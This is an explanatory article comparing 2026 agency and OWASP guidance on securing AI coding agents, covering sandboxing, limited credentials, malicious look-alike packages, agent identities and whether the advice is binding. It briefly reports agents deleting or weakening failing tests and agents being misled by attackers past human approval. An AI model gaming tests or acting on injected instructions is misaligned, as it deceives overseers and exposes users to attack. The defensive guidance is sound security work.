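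On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which is stricter than most coding agents' default settings. In its version, ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security agency, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and to consider whether a simpler tool would do. Using an agent to repair the discount in a container with invented customers would probably meet this standard, but doing so on a laptop that holds the password to the live database would not.

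OWASP writes for programmers who already use these agents, so its advice is more practical. It recommends running the agent in a container or virtual machine, blocking the network when the task doesn't need it, and replacing long-lived credentials with temporary ones that cover only the current task. It also warns that models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and that attackers watch for these names and publish malicious packages under them. The shop's programmer should check that the time-zone package is real and has some history. OWASP suggests being suspicious of any package less than 30 days old. It also warns that agents delete or weaken failing tests, and recommends that a person review every change to a test.

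The NCSC published further advice on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it told organisations to decide first how much autonomy a job needs. It recommended blocking network connections by default, limiting each agent's credentials and making sure someone can halt an agent immediately. It also advised against relying only on the protections built into a model or agent, because these can fail.

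It also recommended giving each agent its own identity. When an agent commits code under the programmer's name, the record looks as if the programmer did the work, and the May guidance warns that such records can delay the discovery of an attack. NIST is working on the same subject in a series of posts that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

All these bodies advise giving agents as little access as the job allows, and none expects better models alone to solve the problem. They also advise keeping people involved, though this is the least certain part of their advice. Rehberger observed in 2025 that human approval was often the main defence against a misled agent, but users of coding agents approve nearly everything.

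The bodies differ more over how far to trust agents. The six agencies would keep them away from sensitive work, while OWASP accepts that they already push code to shared projects and tries to make that safer. OWASP also holds the programmer who commits code responsible for it, no matter who or what wrote it. This rule makes sense for code the programmer has read, but it doesn't address commands the agent ran while working.

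### Which advice is binding

None of these documents creates a legal duty:

| Document | Date | Intended readers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from six agencies | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Recommendations |
| NCSC advice on agents | August 2026 | Mainly organisations that build environments for agents | Interim, until formal guidance replaces it |
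| OWASP's cheat sheet | 2026 | Programmers who use coding agents | Advice from a nonprofit |
| NIST's classification of attacks | November 2026 | People who build, test, use or govern AI systems | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |

The NIST draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) sets out terms for attacks and defences and, according to NIST's announcement, concentrates on attacks against agents. Common terms would make disclosures and tests easier to compare, but the draft is meant to inform later standards and doesn't impose any. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, is also voluntary.

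Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, also states that its report on agents is neither guidance nor a formal regulatory expectation. The NCSC's May advice refers to a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Companies normally have to follow such a standard only if a law or contract requires it.

Existing law still applies to the results. If the shop's agent leaks customers' addresses, the shop has the same duties under data protection law as after any other leak, whether or not it followed the advice. An employer can also make the advice binding on its staff, as OpenAI did when it removed full access from the Codex settings its employees can choose.
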